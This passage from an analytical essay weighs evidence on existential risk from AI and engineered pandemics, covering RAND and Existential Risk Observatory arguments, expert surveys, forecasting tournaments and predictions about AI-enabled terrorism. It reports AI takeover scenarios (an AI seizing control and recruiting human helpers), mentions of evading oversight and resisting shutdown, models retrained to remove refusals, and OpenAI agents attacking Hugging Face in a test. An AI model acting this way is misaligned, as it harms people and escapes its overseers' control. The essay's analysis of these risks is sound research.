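The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a very capable AI need not restrict itself to the three methods RAND chose. Its main argument is that an AI could take control long before it was able to kill everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once in charge, an AI, or a group of people using one, could take as long as it liked to cause extinction by any means it chose.

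The Observatory also thinks RAND put too much weight on an AI's need for capable robots, since an AI could hire people, perhaps with stolen money, or persuade them to help. This is a good point about the early stages of an attack, but the AI could no longer rely on these helpers if the attack killed them.

One commenter objected that the Observatory had changed the question. RAND had deliberately asked whether particular methods could kill everyone, and the commenter thought a good reply should start with a strategy RAND had missed. The Observatory's defender responded that control makes killing easier, since a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as has happened in many genocides.

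The RAND study does not show that humanity would be safe from an AI that had taken power, and was not meant to. But the Observatory assumes the hardest step, taking control of the whole world and keeping it. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and they were free again five years later because other countries defeated Germany. An AI could keep control only if no remaining country were able to defeat it. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

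The reply also supports the argument from misalignment more than it supports the arguments from malicious use and from linked systems. A person who used AI to seize the world would usually want people to rule, so permanent tyranny is a likelier existential outcome of malicious use than extinction. In the argument from linked systems, the systems fail without taking control of anything.

### Thorstad's case that biological risk is overstated

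Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within about a century. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) concludes that Ord's chapter gives far too little argument to support that number.

Some of his evidence concerns how well species and societies survive disease. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. In early 2020, simple measures such as keeping people apart may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province 67-fold. A thousand-page study for the US government of research that makes viruses more dangerous never mentioned existential risk, and its worst modelled outcome was 80 million deaths, or about 1% of humanity.

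Thorstad also thinks Ord made the history of biological weapons sound more frightening than it was. The Soviet programme had 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled over 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. But Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war or even a battle. He also disputes the common claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Ord asks what will happen when such groups can make a pandemic, and Thorstad objects that asking this doesn't amount to an argument.

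Natural diseases rarely wipe out a species, as the rat example illustrates, though a fungus is thought to have wiped out about 90 species of amphibian in recent decades. The Soviet example is weaker evidence than it looks, because an army wants a weapon that acts quickly and spares its own soldiers. A contagious disease could be nearly useless in battle and still be very dangerous to the world.

Thorstad wrote in his essay that nobody thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Several readers objected in the comments. Steven Byrnes replied that the worry is about diseases that kill more than half of the people they infect, not repeats of COVID-19. He added that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it is today, and that nobody can have direct evidence about 2085 yet. Vasco Grilo answered that vaccines and protective equipment would improve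 too, and that Ord still had to justify such a high estimate.

Another commenter questioned Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. One of the earlier essays he relied on cited two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Thorstad replied that he thought the claim was uncontroversial, which doesn't answer the objection.

The most useful exchange was about delivery. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology, argued that a terrorist without a large system for spreading a pathogen would cause a regional incident at most. Jeff Kaufman replied that a contagious disease needs only a few initial infections. He distinguished "wildfire" pandemics, which are obvious but spread too fast to stop, from "stealth" pandemics, which infect many people long before they do much harm. A stealth pandemic would partly overcome the obstacle that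 RAND identified, because communities can't isolate themselves from a disease they don't know about. It would still miss people who had no outside contact while it was spreading. The attacker would also need a pathogen that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone it infects, but only after a long delay, and doctors would have to overlook it for years.

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* is closer to Ord's position, arguing that engineered pandemics could kill more than half the world's people and might cause extinction or a collapse without recovery. The forum post *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts that preventing extinction matters enormously and that pathogens could cause a global catastrophe, but doubts that they threaten human survival.

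Thorstad makes a strong case that Ord did not justify his estimate of 1 in 30. This doesn't show that the true figure is tiny, because a badly supported estimate can still be roughly right. Ord's figure also covers collapse as well as extinction, so evidence that some people would survive counts against only part of it.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

Historical plagues are the most encouraging evidence. Thorstad quotes Ord's observation that Europe's great plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in affected regions without civilisation collapsing across the continent. But medieval farming, unlike much modern farming, did not depend on distant suppliers.

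One of the most detailed attempts to consider worse losses is by Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She considered three disasters:

1. Half of humanity dies, but buildings and machinery survive.
2. Ninety per cent die, with great damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate.
3. All but 0.01% die, again with a damaged world and a changed climate.

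She thought it unlikely in all three cases that the survivors would die out within a generation, though she was less sure about the last. One reason is that survivors would be scattered. If 100 separate groups each had a 95% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of all 100 dying out would be about 0.6%. But their fates would not be independent if the same ten-year winter ruined everyone's crops.

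The number of survivors also affects how long supplies last. The world stores enough grain to feed its present population for about four months. If half of humanity died, the stores would last about eight months. If only 800,000 people were left, the grain would rot long before they could eat it all, although most of it would be far from them. A plague that killed nearly everyone could therefore leave each survivor better supplied than a nuclear war that killed far fewer people but stopped crops growing for years.

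Rodriguez describes her work as a first step, not a decisive one. She did not estimate the chance that humanity would survive but never regain modern technology. That question is more important for linked systems, because the argument for existential risk depends on permanent collapse if extinction can't be shown.

History gives mixed evidence about whether civilisation would recover from a global collapse. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it would probably rediscover it, and many would never lose it. But the Industrial Revolution began only once. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and old machines to copy, but earlier generations have burned much of the coal that was easiest to dig up. Individual societies have taken a long time to recover. Rome had about a million inhabitants at the height of its empire and did not have that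 many again until the twentieth century. Its neighbours kept farming, trading and inventing in the meantime, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave survivors with no such neighbours to learn from.

Slow recovery would not by itself make a collapse existential, but it would leave more time for another disaster. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's warning that a small surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". If survivors had a 0.1% chance each year of rebuilding an industrial society and a 0.01% chance of dying out, they would eventually rebuild in about 91% of cases (0.1 ÷ 0.11), after an average wait of roughly 900 years. If the yearly chance of dying out were also 0.1%, they would rebuild in only half of cases.

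Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that have been extremely rare or have never happened, which makes any estimate of its probability deeply uncertain. The probability of a worldwide industrial collapse is also deeply uncertain, since there has never been one to study.

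## How likely experts think these outcomes are

Researchers have no past existential catastrophes to study, so they have asked people to judge the risk. One of the most detailed attempts is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries.

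Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, they saw the other participants' answers and anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. The survey covered 24 risks, but each person rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030.

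| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

### What counted as a catastrophe

These percentages are high partly because the survey's definition of catastrophe is broad. An event qualified if it killed more than a million people, about one in 8,000 of those alive. COVID-19 killed several times that number. An event also qualified if it cost more than $100 billion, even if it killed nobody. GovAI thought a week-long blackout for 100 million Americans might cost $100 billion. Such a blackout would come close to qualifying, though nearly everyone would survive it.

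A third way to qualify was through damage to society, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which could be existential if it were permanent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may belong with outcomes that kill far more than a million people. Participants gave one figure for all these outcomes together, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks came from mass death and how much from financial losses from hacking.

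The average for weapons and cyberattacks has a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual answers varied more widely. Participants disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are.

Adding the risks together would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap a great deal. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows of the table. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if those 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, but the overlap means they are not. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

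The countermeasures are vague too. Participants had to imagine governments and companies making "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and different people probably imagined different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% suggests participants think the danger is partly preventable, but it isn't an estimate of any particular law's effect.

People who worry about AI may be more likely to study its risks and to answer a survey about them. The researchers and other participants invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. Many participants are co-authors of the paper. Its author list includes David Manheim, Ben Bucknall and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who have written about existential risk, so the survey isn't fully independent of the arguments it might be used to support.

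### Estimates of extinction

In 2023, a much larger survey asked AI researchers, who did not necessarily study AI's dangers, how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

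The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. They had chosen to attend a discussion of AI and existential risk, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced in the meantime. The contrast shows how much an estimate can depend on who is asked.

The 2023 question quoted above does not specify how AI would cause the disaster. The median answer of 5% covers every way it could happen, including a takeover by misaligned AI, so it is not an estimate of the risk from malicious use or from linked automated systems.

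In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a tournament in which forecasters estimated the risk from some of these causes separately. They included specialists in each field and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100.

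| Cause | Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI | Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | Catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons | Extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups' estimates for a pathogen catastrophe differ by a factor of about four, but their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of 100. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives only a rough idea of what its members think, but it suggests that the specialists expected about one pathogen catastrophe in three to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would survive such a catastrophe, and the written arguments are least developed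 on that question.

Participants spent months exchanging arguments and had financial incentives to persuade one another, yet the groups hardly moved closer together. Their record since then doesn't settle who was right. On questions that had been resolved by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low expectations of AI progress, but predicting a test result is very different from predicting whether people could survive a plague.

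### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

In 2025 the same institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic killing more than 100,000. This question is narrower and bears more directly on malicious use.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required screening of synthetic DNA orders and developers kept such models closed and protected them against jailbreaks. Over ten years, these rates would come to about 3%, 14% and 4%.

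Most participants thought AI would not pass the test until after 2030. But testing arranged by the institute showed that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. If the experts' answers are taken at face value, the risk had already increased fivefold before they finished giving their estimates.

However, the experts may have put too much weight on the test. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with mid-2025 models, including o3, were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them. The experts answered before those results came out, and they might now estimate a smaller increase for the same test score. They might also estimate a larger increase for the more capable models released since.

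Human extinction would require roughly 80,000 times as many deaths as an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The study supports the first steps of the argument from malicious use, but not the final step to extinction.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what AI will do to society. The third is personal judgement, and they think expressing it as a precise number makes it look more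 scientific than it is.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate, because forecasts of rare events are hard to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year and another at 0.01%. Fifty years without an extinction would be consistent with both forecasts, since the probability of that outcome is about 95% under the first and 99.5% under the second.

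*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of, and that they tend to imagine future disasters that resemble past ones. It recommends systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios as well as putting numbers on them. This could uncover neglected dangers, but a long list of vivid scenarios can also make a disaster seem more likely than it is.

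The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that does nothing about AI-enabled pathogens is behaving as if the risk were too small to justify acting, even if it never estimates that risk. A rough estimate at least lets other people see and criticise the assumption.

Some decisions require more accurate estimates than others. The safeguards in the epidemic study lowered the median expert's estimate by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average. If a government values each life at $10 million, saving 1,100 lives is worth $11 billion a year. If the experts overestimated the benefit tenfold, it is still worth $1.1 billion. A government could therefore justify spending $500 million a year without knowing which figure was right, but a $5 billion programme would pay for itself only if the experts were roughly correct.

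Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible. Their objection is strongest against measures that have large downsides and are justified only if the risk estimate is right, such as banning open-weight models.

Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts give few such numbers in the International AI Safety Report of 2026. They describe the evidence and where specialists disagree. They note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more in hacking. This approach is more transparent than an unexplained percentage, but it leaves governments to decide how much to spend on a danger that tests could not rule out.

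### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to take decades to do it. A laboratory may invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs inside them. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, such as in hospitals and power companies, because strict rules apply there.

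If that is right, societies have time to notice problems and adapt, and linked automated systems will not suddenly take over vital services. On malicious use, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences belong outside the model, at the points where an attacker would have to act. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same message went to a million strangers. For biological weapons, the equivalent is a DNA supplier that checks its orders. They also warn that keeping AI in the hands of a few companies would make everyone depend on those companies' security.

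Some of what happened in 2026 is consistent with this view. European shops recovered quickly after attackers switched off their refrigerators, and ordinary security measures could have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. The June letter on DNA screening, which Kapoor signed, also asked for a downstream defence.

Other events fit less well. OpenAI's agents caused harm during a test inside the company, before any customer had adopted the system, so slow adoption offered no protection. The rules and habits that slow adoption in a hospital also don't apply to a criminal. Slow adoption could even be a disadvantage if attackers use new tools within weeks while utilities take months to install a security fix, because downstream defences work only if the people responsible for them keep up.

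In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that by "normal" they don't mean trivial or predictable. That November they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superhuman AI arriving within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI more capable than people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon, and that today's unreliable systems should not control critical infrastructure. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how soon such AI will arrive and how fast people will hand things over to it.

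### Whether the subject is a distraction

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. On their reading, critics claim that the talk has four effects:

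1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves.
3. It lets companies direct public attention to future risks.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for any of these. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. Executives have long been influential in other industries too, where they usually play down the risks of their products. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

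They also deny that attention is always limited in this way, because concern about one danger can increase interest in others. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with discrimination but might do nothing about existential risk. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a critic might want an independent assessment. Their evidence also shows only that attention to present harms continued. It might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

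In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used experiments to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They had 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI, some warning of catastrophe and others covering present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how a parliament would use its limited time for AI or how a foundation would divide its grants.

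The objection is also weaker against the arguments from malicious use and linked systems than against the argument from misalignment. A water company that replaces its default passwords protects itself against both today's criminals and a future catastrophe. If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms could accumulate into a collapse, reducing present harms is one way to prevent it.

### Whether people are the real danger

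Another common objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are greedy, careless or malicious. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. On this view, governments should deal with those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway, and needn't spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

Supporters of the argument from malicious use can accept most of this, but would add that AI matters because it could give more people the means to do harm. Restricting those means may also be easier than changing people's desire to do harm.

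Swoboda and colleagues add that some dangers can arise without any obvious human failing. For example, several research teams might each publish a harmless result that becomes dangerous when someone combines it with the others. If a defender of the argument called the failure to foresee this a human frailty too, every technological accident would count as one, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

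They also consider the reply that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, for instance by refusing to build it or to give it weapons. They doubt that the later chances would help much against a superintelligence. People do have such chances with today's systems but can miss them, as OpenAI's staff did after the alarm in June.

### Predictions about AI-enabled terrorism

Forecasts about the next few years are easier to check than forecasts about extinction. The Belfer Center paper published on 15 October 2026 makes nine predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI enables. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The survey of 272 specialists set much higher thresholds,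 at 1 million deaths and $100 billion in losses, so an attack could fulfil the predictions and still be almost no evidence about human survival.

Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks developers can make misuse very difficult if they combine all the best protections, such as filtering dangerous research out of the training data and monitoring users. He says retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that Hugging Face hosts some 15,000 models that people have already altered to stop them refusing harmful requests.

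This prediction could be hard to disprove. After an attack, almost any closed model that had helped the attackers would look poorly safeguarded. To test the prediction fairly, someone would have to rate the main models' safeguards before any attack.

Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He also says that something will happen eventually, but that prediction has no deadline, so it can't be disproved. His more testable forecast is that an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, based on open models' usual lag of about six months.

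Other terrorism specialists expect less dramatic changes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

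Some groups have used AI for more than propaganda. Antonia Juelich, who also co-wrote the Belfer paper, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. Her article *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), republished by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that the group has used leading AI models since 2023 to make its bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and improve its own security. Chatbots are now cheap and reliable, so a preference for such tools is not a reason to avoid them.

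The interviews show that a violent group found AI useful, but not how many more people it killed as a result. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and there is no similar group without AI for comparison. Juelich writes that such cases have not reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI companies warn about. The cases also involve conventional weapons, so even an AI-assisted bombing that killed hundreds of people would fall outside the Belfer predictions.
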